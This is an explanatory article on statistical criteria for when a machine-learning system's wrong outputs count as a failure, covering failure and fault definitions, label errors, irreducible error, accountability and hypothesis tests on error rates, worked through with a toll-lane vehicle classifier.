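# When a wrong output counts as a failure of a machine-learning system: statistical criteria

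## What do "failure", "fault" and "counterexample" mean for a machine-learning system?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software without writing out the rules for its task. Developers collect example inputs with the right outputs, and a training program adjusts a mathematical model until it reproduces most of those outputs. The model must then handle new inputs, and developers release it knowing that some of its outputs will be wrong. With ordinary software, one test result that contradicts the specification is enough to call the program faulty. ML testers often need a statistical criterion instead, so they count the wrong outputs and check whether there are more than the requirement allows.

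Suppose a camera photographs each vehicle in a motorway toll lane, a model classifies it as "car", "lorry" or "motorcycle", and the operator charges by class. One wet evening, the model classifies a lorry as "car". Whether the system has failed depends on what the operator specified and on whether "the system" means the model or the whole toll plaza, so nobody can tell from the photograph alone.

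Until someone settles those points, a neutral term helps. A *wrong output* is a single output that differs from the *reference answer*, the output that testers take as correct for that input, usually because a person has labelled the input. The lorry is a wrong output, but it may or may not be a failure. According to guidance for testers, there is no settled general rule for when a wrong output counts as a failure.

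### Failure and fault

The most widely repeated definitions come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' glossary of software engineering terms (IEEE, 1990). It defines a *failure* as the "inability of a system or component to perform its required functions", and adds the condition "within specified performance requirements". A *fault* in a program is "an incorrect step, process, or data definition". A fault exists whether or not anyone runs the program, but a failure appears only in operation.

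The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) presents the same distinction as a causal chain, in which a person makes a mistake, the mistake leaves a defect (the board's preferred word for a fault), and the defect may cause a failure when the code runs. Some defects always cause a failure when executed, some do so only in particular circumstances, and some never do. Something outside this chain can also cause a failure, such as radiation disturbing a device.

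In both accounts, whether an error counts as a failure depends on what is "required" of the system. Suppose the toll operator ordered a camera that classifies at least 98 of every 100 vehicles correctly. Misclassifying one lorry as a car does not show that the camera is unable to do that. But if the contract forbids any lorry to pass at the car rate, and the camera alone sets the charge, that single error is enough to show a failure.

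IEEE's glossary also lists four meanings of "error". One is an incorrect result, such as a computed 12 where the right answer is 10, and a note mentions the convention of calling this a "failure". By that convention, the lorry is a failure simply because the output is incorrect. The convention does no harm for a program that adds numbers, because the right result is also what the requirement specifies, but the two can differ for a trained model.

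IEEE replaced the glossary in 2010 with a joint international standard, and the newer definitions are worded slightly differently. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, lists one that defines a failure as an *event* in which a system or component does not perform a required function "within specified limits". ISTQB's own glossary has nearly the same sentence, in the copy published by the training provider imbus. "Event" suggests a single occurrence rather than the lasting condition suggested by "inability", so the newer wording better suits anyone who wants to count every misread lorry as a failure. But it still includes limits, and it leaves open whether a limit may be a permitted share of wrong outputs.

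Faults are harder to identify in ML than failures. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines an *ML bug* as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones. The item may be the data, the learning program (the code that developers write to build and check the model) or the framework (the underlying software library). The misread lorry might result from a training set with hardly any lorries in rain, a badly chosen training setting, or a library that computes something incorrectly. The survey also uses "bug" for the difference in behaviour itself. Using "fault" for the flaw and "failure" for what results from it keeps the two distinct.

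A programmer debugging ordinary code can hope to find the faulty line, but no line in the toll camera's code describes a lorry. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing machine learning based systems* that the code of an ML model is usually just a few library calls, while the decision rule is learned from the training data and stored in numerical weights that people can barely interpret. They add that perfect generalisation from training data to new data is generally impossible. So a wrong output may well occur without any particular flaw that a developer could find and remove.

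### Examples in place of a specification

A *counterexample* is an input on which a system violates a stated claim about its behavior. If the claim is that a program puts any list of numbers in ascending order, a single list that it sorts incorrectly refutes the claim. The term is common in formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier, which is software that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have. The verifier returns yes or no, and with a "no" it typically supplies a counterexample, in this case a run of the system that breaks the property.

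A counterexample requires a claim precise enough to refute, and for many ML tasks nobody knows how to write one. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the module of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and they think that writing a specification may even be impossible for some tasks. The toll camera has the same problem, since no engineer can define a lorry in terms of pixels. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports this difficulty for images and similar data in general. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) says that verifying ML differs from ordinary verification because the model is probabilistic and because the data must be part of the verification problem, alongside the model and the property.

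Instead of a specification, developers have a set of examples with reference answers. People produce most of these answers by hand, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies often buy them from labelling firms. They also quote an older remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answers were known. The labels fix the correct output for the photographs in the set, but they don't provide a rule for the next vehicle, and somebody still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

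Whether the lorry is a counterexample therefore depends on the claim. It refutes "this camera classifies every vehicle correctly", but is only weak evidence against "this camera classifies at least 98% of vehicles correctly".

### The component and the whole system

An *ML component* is a trained model that turns inputs into outputs inside a larger product. The *ML-based system* is the whole product, including the ordinary software, the hardware and the people around the model. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a transcription service. One component turns speech into text. The account pages, payment function, database and monitoring around it are not trained on data.

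Other parts of a system can correct its model's errors. Suppose the toll plaza also has a sensor in the road that counts axles. The sensor counts the lorry's five axles, the model outputs "car", and the billing software detects the mismatch and forwards the photograph to a clerk, who charges the lorry rate. The plaza has done what its operator required, even though the model's output was wrong. Riccio and colleagues base their account of failure on this possibility. They keep IEEE's 1990 definitions and argue that, since mispredictions are bound to happen, a robust system should detect when its model's prediction is uncertain and take countermeasures. They call the inability to do this a *data-sensitive fault*, IEEE's term for a fault that causes failures only for certain patterns of data. On their view, the repair may be to add a missing safeguard rather than to change the model.

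A more detailed case is the emergency-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which its developers run only in a simulator. Radar detects objects ahead of the car, and the system calculates the time to collision. When the radar detects something, the ML component classifies the camera image as showing a pedestrian or not. A separate check looks for images unlike any seen before, and a braking module applies full braking power. If the ML component mistakes a traffic cone in the car's path for a pedestrian and the separate check lets the image through, the component's wrong output leads to wrong behaviour of the whole car, which brakes for what the developers call a ghost.

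Problems elsewhere in a system can also disrupt its ML component. Morovati and colleagues inspected 386 reported issues from 40 open-source systems and found that nearly half of the genuine ones affected ML components. Some of these began outside the component. In one case, a problem in a server's output channel disrupted a model's interactive learning. IEEE's definition covers "a system or component", so "the camera failed" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies whether the model's requirement or the plaza's went unmet.

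### Absolute requirements and rate requirements

An *absolute requirement* must hold for every input, so one counterexample breaks it. For example, Seshia and colleagues require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from any other object while it is moving. If the moving car comes too close even once, it breaches the requirement, no matter how far it has driven safely before. Seshia and colleagues deliberately chose a rule for the whole car because it is easy to state exactly and doesn't mention the ML component, for which nobody can write a specification.

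In mathematical form, such requirements contain the words "for every". Zhang and colleagues define one for a model *h* and a particular input *x*, under the name of local adversarial robustness:

for every *x′* with ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ δ, *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*)

The double bars measure how far the altered input *x′* lies from the original, and δ is the largest alteration under consideration. For a photograph from the toll lane, the formula means that altering the pixels by less than δ must not change the model's answer. A single such alteration that produces a different answer violates the formula. The formula does not test whether the answer is right, so a model that outputs "car" for the lorry and for all its slightly altered copies satisfies it.

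A *rate requirement* limits how often wrong outputs may occur over stated inputs. For the toll lane it could read: of the vehicles that use this lane, the model may put no more than 2% in the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues' definition of correctness supplies the mathematics. They write *D* for the distribution of future inputs, *h*(*x*) for the model's output and *c*(*x*) for the true label, and define the correctness of the model as the probability that output and label agree:

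*E*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*

The toll requirement is then 1 − *E*(*h*) ≤ 0.02. A model exactly at the limit will misread about 200 vehicles in every 10,000. The requirement allows for these mistakes, so no single one of them is the failure. If the model breaks the requirement, the failure lies in its behaviour over all the traffic and did not happen at a particular time.

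IEEE's glossary defines *failure rate* as the number of failures per hour, per transaction or per run. Computing it requires first deciding which events are failures. Under a rate requirement, we instead count wrong outputs and use the word "failure" only when there are too many.

One input is enough to show that a system violates an absolute requirement, but not a rate requirement. Testers cannot measure *E*(*h*) directly, because *D* includes vehicles that have not arrived yet, so they have to infer from a sample whether the system meets a rate requirement.

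### The statistical terms, on a coin

The system's output for each vehicle in the toll lane is like a coin toss. It is either right or wrong, and nobody can directly observe the long-run share of each outcome. Suppose a gambler claims that his coin is fair, and a sceptic tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that stands unless the data would be too improbable if it were true. In this example, the null hypothesis is the gambler's claim that the coin lands heads half the time. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The probability that a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.021, so that is the p-value. Before tossing, the sceptic should have fixed a *significance level*, which is the highest probability she accepts of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. At the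 customary level of 5%, she rejects the claim. If she had seen 14 heads, the p-value would have been 0.058 and she would not have rejected it.

She may reject a fair coin, which statisticians call a type I error, or fail to reject a loaded one, a type II error. The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the chance of getting at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is only 42%, so that is the test's power against this bias. With 100 tosses, she would reject the coin at 59 or more heads, and the power would rise to about 99%.

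A *confidence bound* gives a number rather than a test's yes or no. To get one from her 15 heads in 20 tosses, the sceptic finds the heads rate at which 15 or more heads would have a probability of exactly 5%. That rate, about 54%, is her 95% lower bound. If she repeated the 20 tosses many times with the same coin and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below the true rate. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repetitions, not the probability that this coin's heads rate is above 54%.

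People similarly misread a p-value of 0.021 as a 2.1% probability that the coin is fair. Suppose a drawer holds 1,000 coins, of which 990 are fair and ten land heads 70% of the time, and each is tossed 20 times. About 20 of the fair coins and four of the loaded ones will show 15 or more heads, which gives a p-value of 0.021 or less. Roughly five in six of the coins that the test rejects are therefore fair. The p-value also does not measure the size of the bias, since even a tiny bias produces a very small p-value after enough tosses. Nor does a large p-value show that a coin is fair, since even a coin with two heads gives a p-value of 0.06 after four tosses.

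## Why is one wrong output usually not taken as proof of failure?

Many ML testers hold that a model can fail only in its behaviour over many inputs. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) write in *Testing ML-based Systems*, a draft guide from the KI-LOK research project, that a single wrong output, such as one misrecognised face, cannot prove an error, because ML-based systems usually infer their outputs probabilistically. They recommend that testers run many similar tests and check whether the number of false results is statistically significant. They apply the same rule to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning equipment.

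The draft sounds less certain elsewhere. Training makes a model work as expected on average, so somebody can always find a case in which its decision is poor or plainly wrong. According to the draft, it is "not defined sufficiently" whether such deviations are individual failures. The draft also raises but does not answer the question of what testers should conclude about a system that beats every comparable system on average but does clearly badly in one case.

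Much of this text reappears, with softer wording, in *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The earlier text claims that one counterexample cannot prove an error. ETSI writes that a single unexpected result "does not necessarily indicate a failure", which allows for exceptions such as an output that a contract forbids outright. The sentence about functional safety now refers to a system's "intended purpose". ETSI also broadens the admission about individual deviations, saying that both whether they count as failures and which kinds do remain insufficiently defined.

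*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, a textbook by Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), argues from how training works that one wrong output usually does not prove failure. Training searches a set of possible programs for one that fits the examples. Nobody knows whether the set contains a program that is always right, and if it does, the search may not find it. Developers therefore settle for a model that is right most of the time on new data of the same type. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that a bug usually shows only in the model's aggregated behaviour, and that a requirement should limit an error rate, for example by allowing the model to get the type wrong for at most 5% of vehicles. In one of their exercises, a function returns *x*² only in some percentage *p* of cases, and the reader has to write a test that finds *p*. A tester who enters 3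 into an ordinary squaring function and gets 10 can report a bug straight away, but here she has to call the function many times and count how often it is right.

### The reference answer may be wrong

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines the correct result of a test, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of deciding whether a test has passed. For a trained classifier, the labels serve as the oracle. Calling an output wrong therefore means only that it differs from the label, which may itself be mistaken.

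Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, looked for such cases in ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each with one label from a list of a thousand classes. Liem and Panichella ran four well-known models on all of them and picked out the 2,269 images (4.5%) for which no model had the label among its five most probable classes. They then computed the entropy of each prediction:

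*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to class *i*. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. If four models confidently agree on a class other than the label, the label is suspect. For one photograph labelled "bucket", all four gave "baseball" with full confidence, and the baseball is the more conspicuous object. Other mismatches arose because the list of classes has separate entries for "laptop" and "notebook". Liem and Panichella conclude that many of the apparent mistakes may not be true errors. They did not count how many, so the 4.5% is not an estimate of label errors.

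Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted wrong labels in ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with a range from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a large collection of quick drawings. ImageNet had 2,916 wrong labels, about 6%. The workers agreed on a better label for only 1,428 of these. For most of the others, they judged that the image showed both candidate objects or neither, or they reached no majority.

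These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators label ImageNet's 50,000 images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the thousand classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, suggests why flagging finds too few errors. Seven annotators reviewed labels over about two years and found a wrong or doubtful one on 11.8% of the test pages, while the flagging method that Northcutt and colleagues had used put the error rate at 2 to 6%. That method relies on a model trained on the labels under audit, and the model had learned the mistakes that the labellers made consistently.

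Labellers also leave things out. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four image collections whose labels are meant to mark the position of every object. The number of marked objects rose by 40% in COCO, which shows everyday scenes, and by 60% in KITTI, which shows street traffic. Many of the added objects are tiny or half hidden, and some lie in regions that the first labellers deliberately skipped. Still, when a detector correctly marks an unlabelled car, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

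Even when every model is marked wrong on an image, the image's label may be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked for such cases using 66 classifiers and the new ImageNet labels. All 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 images. Where the annotators had reached a decision, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% had one labelled object and a correct label that no model gave. The new labels can also be wrong. When Guo compared them with an older relabelling of the same images, the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of them.

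When labels contain errors, a single mismatch between output and label is weaker evidence against a more accurate model, because labeling mistakes cause a larger share of its mismatches. In the toll lane, suppose the clerks who label the photographs get 1% of them wrong, the model misclassifies 2%, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. About a third of the outputs recorded as wrong are then due to the clerks' mistakes. If a better model misclassifies only 0.5%, the clerks' mistakes account for about two thirds.

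Label errors are a good reason to check a wrong output by hand before calling it a failure, but they are not a reason to prefer counting errors to examining single cases, because they distort the count too. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a camera that classifies every vehicle correctly will show 3% wrong outputs and appear to break a 2% limit. Bad labels can also hide errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduce systematic label mistakes more than smaller ones do, and a test against those labels scores the copied mistakes as correct. A clerk can re-examine one disputed photograph in a minute, but correcting a whole test set can take years.

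### The input may not settle the answer

Even with perfect labels, some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose heavy spray reduces some toll photographs to a grey rectangle, and 70% of the vehicles in them are lorries and 30% are cars. A model makes the fewest errors on these photographs by always outputting "lorry", and it is still wrong 30% of the time. If they make up 1% of all the photographs, they add 0.3 percentage points to the error rate of even the best possible model.

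Statisticians call the total of such unavoidable errors the *irreducible error*, or Bayes error. For an input *x*, let Pr(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the true class is *c*. The best rule picks the most probable class, so its error rate is:

irreducible error = the average, over inputs *x* drawn from *D*, of 1 − max Pr(*c* | *x*)

The maximum runs over the classes *c*, and *D* is again the distribution of future inputs. If the irreducible error of the toll photographs is 0.3%, no model given only these photographs can meet a limit of 0.2%. In that case, the operator cannot tell from one car misread in heavy spray whether this model is worse than another.

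Nobody can observe Pr(*c* | *x*) directly. Penquitt and colleagues approximate it by asking at least 11 people to classify each object, and 11 more when the case is ambiguous. They record each class's share of the answers as a *soft label*. If six people say "car" and five say "lorry", it is hard to fault a model for either answer. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to what an image contains. Penquitt and colleagues had to correct for annotators tending to accept the class suggested to them. Experts may also see what lay annotators miss. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that actually shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. The annotators settled the matter by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

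Irreducible error is also irreducible only for a given input. One of Liem and Panichella's images has the label "kneepad", given by someone who saw the whole photograph. The models need images of a fixed size, and the standard cropping left only a white patch, from which no model could have identified a kneepad. But whoever wrote the cropping step could have prevented the error, so even when the ML component is not at fault because its input is undecidable, the system around it can be.

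ETSI's "natural" error rate, which the institute thinks developers should accept within limits, is a different quantity. ETSI notes that recognising objects is in principle deterministic, and that chance enters because developers know too little about the inputs and have to learn from a selection of examples. Training on more photographs of lorries in rain might remove some of those errors. A developer who calls an error unavoidable therefore needs to say whether no model could have avoided it, or only that this model, trained on these data, could not.

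### What it takes to contradict a rate

Even if the label is right and the photograph is clear, one misread lorry doesn't show a failure under the operator's 2% limit. If errors occur independently, a camera with an error rate of exactly 2% has an 87% chance of misreading at least one of 100 vehicles. An inspector who rejected every camera that made an error in a 100-vehicle test would therefore reject 87% of the cameras exactly at the limit, and 39% of those with an error rate of only 0.5%.

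The misread lorry is still evidence of a higher error rate, because a camera with a 4% error rate is twice as likely as one with a 2% rate to misread a vehicle the inspector picks at random. But 34 correct readings outweigh that error, and a motorway camera may make that many in a minute or two.

Strictly speaking, no number of errors is enough to contradict the claim that the rate is 2%. If the true rate is *r* and the errors are independent, the probability of exactly *k* wrong outputs among *n* vehicles is:

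Pr(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) · *r*ᵏ · (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* vehicles out of *n*. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the probability of *k* errors is greater than zero for every *k* from 0 to *n*. A camera with a true error rate of 2% could misread 100 vehicles in a row, although the probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. An error is impossible only when *r* is 0, as under an absolute requirement.

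In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), Karl Popper held that observations must be able to contradict a scientific theory. Yet physics is full of probability statements, which no finite series of observations can strictly contradict. Popper accepted this and proposed, as a methodological rule, that scientists should not attribute a large deviation to chance if they can reproduce it, and should instead treat the hypothesis as falsified in practice.

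The philosopher Donald Gillies made such a rule more precise in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements* (1971). Roughly, the tester chooses a set of outcomes that together have a small probability under the hypothesis, and each of which is much less probable than the most likely outcome. If the observed outcome falls in this set, the tester regards the hypothesis as falsified. The second condition is needed because even the most likely outcome can have a small probability. If a camera has a 2% error rate, the most likely result over 10,000 vehicles is exactly 200 errors, but the probability of exactly 200 is only about 3%. Without the second condition, the tester could reject the claim of a 2% error rate after observing exactly 200 errors.

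Testers have to choose how small the probability must be before they call the result a failure, because the data don't determine this threshold. It is the significance level from the coin example, and the next section applies it to given counts.

Once testers have adopted a decision rule, one wrong output can sometimes be enough to show a failure. Suppose a supplier claims that its camera misreads one vehicle in a million, but the camera misreads one of the first thousand. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one error that early is about 0.1%, so an operator testing at the 5% level would reject the claim. With a 2% limit, one error would be enough only if the inspector had decided beforehand to test no more than two vehicles. A single wrong output is usually weak evidence because the limit allows many errors and the camera has read many other vehicles correctly.

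An operator can also write the requirement so that it can be checked by counting, without statistical inference, for example "at most 200 wrong outputs among the next 10,000 vehicles". The 201st wrong output then breaks the requirement, whatever the long-run rate. However, the operator learns of the breach only after the camera has misread 201 vehicles.

In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing asks what a counterexample to an ML model would be. If the claim is that the model gets at most 2% of traffic wrong, a counterexample would have to be a set of misread inputs that together make up more than 2% of the traffic. Software for verifying probabilistic models already produces such counterexamples, which are sets of runs whose probabilities add up to more than the claim allows. It can add up these probabilities because its users have written them into the model being verified.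 The toll operator has only a sample of past traffic and doesn't know how often each kind of photograph will occur. Even a large number of misread lorry photographs therefore contradicts the 2% claim only if the inspector can also say how she collected them.

### Expected errors as an excuse

If no single error counts as a failure, it can seem that no one is accountable for errors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) applies to ML an argument that Helen Nissenbaum made about ordinary software in 1996. She argued that because everyone expects programs to have bugs, people accept the harm bugs cause as a by-product of the technology and hold no one accountable. The paper argues that this excuse is more plausible for ML. Even the best models are imperfect, and developers usually distrust a model with 100% accuracy because it has probably overfitted its training data.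 Developers can therefore treat a harmful error as inevitable.

Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), describes engineers who show that a tumour-detection system is 94% accurate and confirm the figure in practice. If the system then misses a patient's tumour, the miss counts as one of the expected errors. Cooper adds that relying on mathematical guarantees can draw attention away from the people who should answer for the harm.

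The objection does not change the statistics, since one missed tumour is still compatible with 94% accuracy. It applies to the further conclusion that nobody is responsible for the error. Someone can be responsible for an error that does not breach the requirement.

Defenders of rate requirements can reply that the excuse works best when nobody has said how many errors to expect. Suppose the toll operator publishes the 2% limit and the counting method before the camera goes into service. If the camera then misreads 300 of 10,000 vehicles, the operator can't call that the normal imperfection of ML or raise the limit after seeing the count. It also can't claim that errors were unexpected, because it has announced that it may charge about 200 in every 10,000 drivers the wrong rate. People can therefore fairly ask what it has arranged for those drivers, such as a quick refund.

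I find this reply convincing against developers who stretch the word "expected" after the fact.

The 2% limit may not be the right one, and the drivers may have had no say in it. The right limit can also change. Cooper and co-authors point out that, with better debugging tools, some bugs once considered "inevitable" are now seen as signs of careless work. Similarly, setting a limit of 2% may look careless once other cameras achieve 0.5%.

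The reply also offers little to a person harmed by an expected error. Cooper and co-authors draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. A rate requirement creates such a relation between the camera's supplier and the toll operator, who can demand an explanation when the error count is too high. A lorry driver whose wrong charge falls within the 2% has no claim under the requirement, and a count within the limit gives no one a reason to look into his case, even if the cause is as easy to repair as a badly chosen crop. Because a rate gives every error the same weight, errors with grave consequences may need a separate rule under which a single one counts as a failure.

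## How does a statistical test turn counted errors into a verdict?

An ordinary software test ends in a pass or a fail, but Ackerman and colleagues point out that an experiment on an ML system ends in a statistic, such as an average, and somebody must then decide whether it is good enough. A significance test is a rule for making this decision, and it works only if the tester sets the rule before seeing the statistic.

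### From the requirement to the count

Another toll operator, less strict than the one with the 2% limit, allows its camera to misclassify up to 5% of vehicles. The inspector first writes this as a requirement that the error rate *r*, over the vehicles that use this lane, is at most 0.05. For now she uses the requirement itself, *r* ≤ 0.05, as the null hypothesis, so the camera counts as compliant unless it makes too many errors to attribute to chance. She sets the significance level at 5%.

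She also has to settle the smallest breach worth detecting. A camera with an error rate of 5.1% breaks the requirement, but she would need about 300,000 photographs to tell it reliably from a camera at 5%, and the operator may not care about the difference. A rate of 10% would cost the operator a lot in refunds, so it wants at least an 80% chance of catching that. A standard approximation then gives the sample size:

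*n* ≈ [(*z*₁√(*r*₀(1 − *r*₀)) + *z*₂√(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁))) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)]²

Here *r*₀ is the limit (0.05) and *r*₁ the breach (0.10). The constants *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities 5% and 20%, respectively. The formula gives 150 vehicles. To detect a rate of 7% with the same power, she would need about 820. She chooses 200, which leaves some margin for the approximation.

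Next she draws 200 vehicles at random from the lane's traffic, compares each output with its reference answer, and counts the wrong ones. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the probability of *k* or more wrong outputs is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

Pr(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(200, *i*) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from *k* to 200

She uses exactly 5% because, of all the error rates allowed under the null hypothesis, it makes a high count most likely. At that rate, the probability of at least 15 errors is 7.8% and the probability of at least 16 is 4.4%, so she will reject the camera at 16 or more. The same formula gives the exact power of her rule at other rates, which is 86% if the true rate is 10% but only 33% if it is 7%.

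The camera misreads 12 of the 200 vehicles. That is 6%, which is over the 5% limit, but a camera with a true error rate of exactly 5% would misread 12 or more 30% of the time, so she has not shown that the camera fails. If she had tested 2,000 vehicles and found 120 errors, also 6%, she would have rejected the camera, because one with a true error rate of 5% would make that many errors or more only about 2.5% of the time.

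A trained model usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same photograph, but it still has a probability of error because chance affects which photographs it receives. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain this for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either right or wrong on each input, and chance enters through the surroundings, which determine the inputs that arrive.

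The binomial formula also assumes that the result for one vehicle gives no information about the result for the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a case where this assumption holds only roughly. A monitor in a self-driving car repeatedly decides during a journey whether to intervene, and consecutive decisions may depend on each other. In the toll lane, if each group of ten neighbouring photographs always gave the same result, 200 photographs would provide no more information than 20. The inspector avoids this problem by choosing vehicles at random from many days instead of photographing them all on one wet evening.

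### Who has to prove what

The inspector has not shown that the camera complies, either. To show that, she would have to reject the opposite null hypothesis, *r* ≥ 0.05, by finding so few errors that a camera at the limit would rarely do as well. A camera at the limit would make 12 errors or fewer 80% of the time, which is the lower-tail probability Pr(*X* ≤ 12). She could claim compliance at the 5% level only if she found four errors or fewer.

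| Wrong outputs in 200 | Probability of at least this many at a 5% rate | Probability of at most this many at a 5% rate | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.1% | 2.6% | the camera complies |
| 5 | 97.4% | 6.2% | neither |
| 12 | 30.0% | 79.6% | neither |
| 15 | 7.8% | 95.6% | neither |
| 16 | 4.4% | 97.6% | the camera fails |

Any count from 5 to 15 shows neither a breach nor compliance, so the null hypothesis determines which side loses. If the operator must prove a breach, a camera with a 7% error rate avoids rejection 67% of the time. If the supplier must prove compliance, a camera with a 3% error rate is denied acceptance 72% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate 37% of the time. Butler and Finelli use the traditional terms *producer's risk* for rejecting a good system and *consumer's risk* for accepting a bad one. Their null hypothesis is that the system is reliable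 enough, so their significance level limits the producer's risk.

The KI-LOK draft advises checking whether the number of false results is statistically significant, which likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a failure. A supplier can exploit this by keeping the test small. With ten vehicles, the inspector would need three errors to reject the camera, and she would reject a camera with a 10% error rate only 7% of the time. If the supplier has to prove compliance instead, a small test puts the supplier at a disadvantage, because even zero errors on ten vehicles would not show that the error rate is below 5%.

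The reasons for choosing one null hypothesis over another are practical, not statistical. An operator deciding whether to buy a camera can reasonably ask the supplier for proof, because the supplier can afford more testing and gains from the sale. An operator who wants to fine the supplier for a breach should probably have to prove the breach. A contract can contain both rules if it states when each applies. Otherwise, each side can claim that the same 12 errors don't prove the other's case.

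A confidence bound avoids choosing between the two tests in advance. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact method for counts in 1934. For 12 errors in 200, the lower bound *r*ₗ and the upper bound *r*ᵤ are the solutions of two equations:

Pr(*X* ≥ 12 | *r*ₗ) = 0.05 and Pr(*X* ≤ 12 | *r*ᵤ) = 0.05

The solutions are 3.5% and 9.5%. Each is a 95% bound on its own, and together they form a 90% interval. The 5% requirement lies between them, so neither test reached a verdict. A lower bound above 5% would have meant rejection, and an upper bound below 5% would have shown compliance. The interval also shows the operator how far the camera's error rate could plausibly be from the limit, which the two tests do not. It could be well below the limit or nearly twice the limit.

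### What one error costs

The cheapest way to show compliance is to plan for a test without any errors. Suppose a supplier wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its camera's error rate is below 1%. A camera at exactly 1% reads *n* random vehicles without an error with probability 0.99ⁿ. The supplier needs this probability to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

It therefore takes 299 vehicles without an error. If the plan allows one error, a camera at 1% can pass in two ways, with no error or with exactly one, and the sum of the two probabilities must stay below 5%:

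0.99ⁿ + *n* · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The left side is 5.02% at 472 vehicles and 4.98% at 473, so the test needs 473 vehicles. One counterexample adds 174 vehicles to the test, and a second would add another 155, for a total of 628.

The shorter test is harder for a good camera to pass. A camera with an error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, gets through 299 vehicles without an error only 74% of the time. It passes the 473-vehicle test, which allows one error, 92% of the time. A supplier confident that its camera is good may therefore prefer to pay for the longer test.

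Engineers have long used zero-failure tests for expensive hardware, where each trial may destroy a part. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies them to software that estimates a shopper's age from a photograph. If the software takes a 16-year-old for an adult, the shop may break the law, but if it takes an adult for a minor, an assistant only has to check the person's age. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues therefore require that the software mistake no minor in the test for an adult, and then measure how many adults it lets through without a check.

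In their procedure, the tester runs the software on a set of photographs of people aged 12 to 17 and sets the threshold for buying just above the highest age estimate, so that no minor in the set passes. By the formula above, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% requires about 60, 600 and 1,500 photographs, respectively. In a simulation that added random errors to true ages, sets of these sizes led to thresholds of 23.4, 26.9 and 25.1 years. With the 25.1-year threshold, 77% of all adults and 94% of those over 25 could buy without a check.

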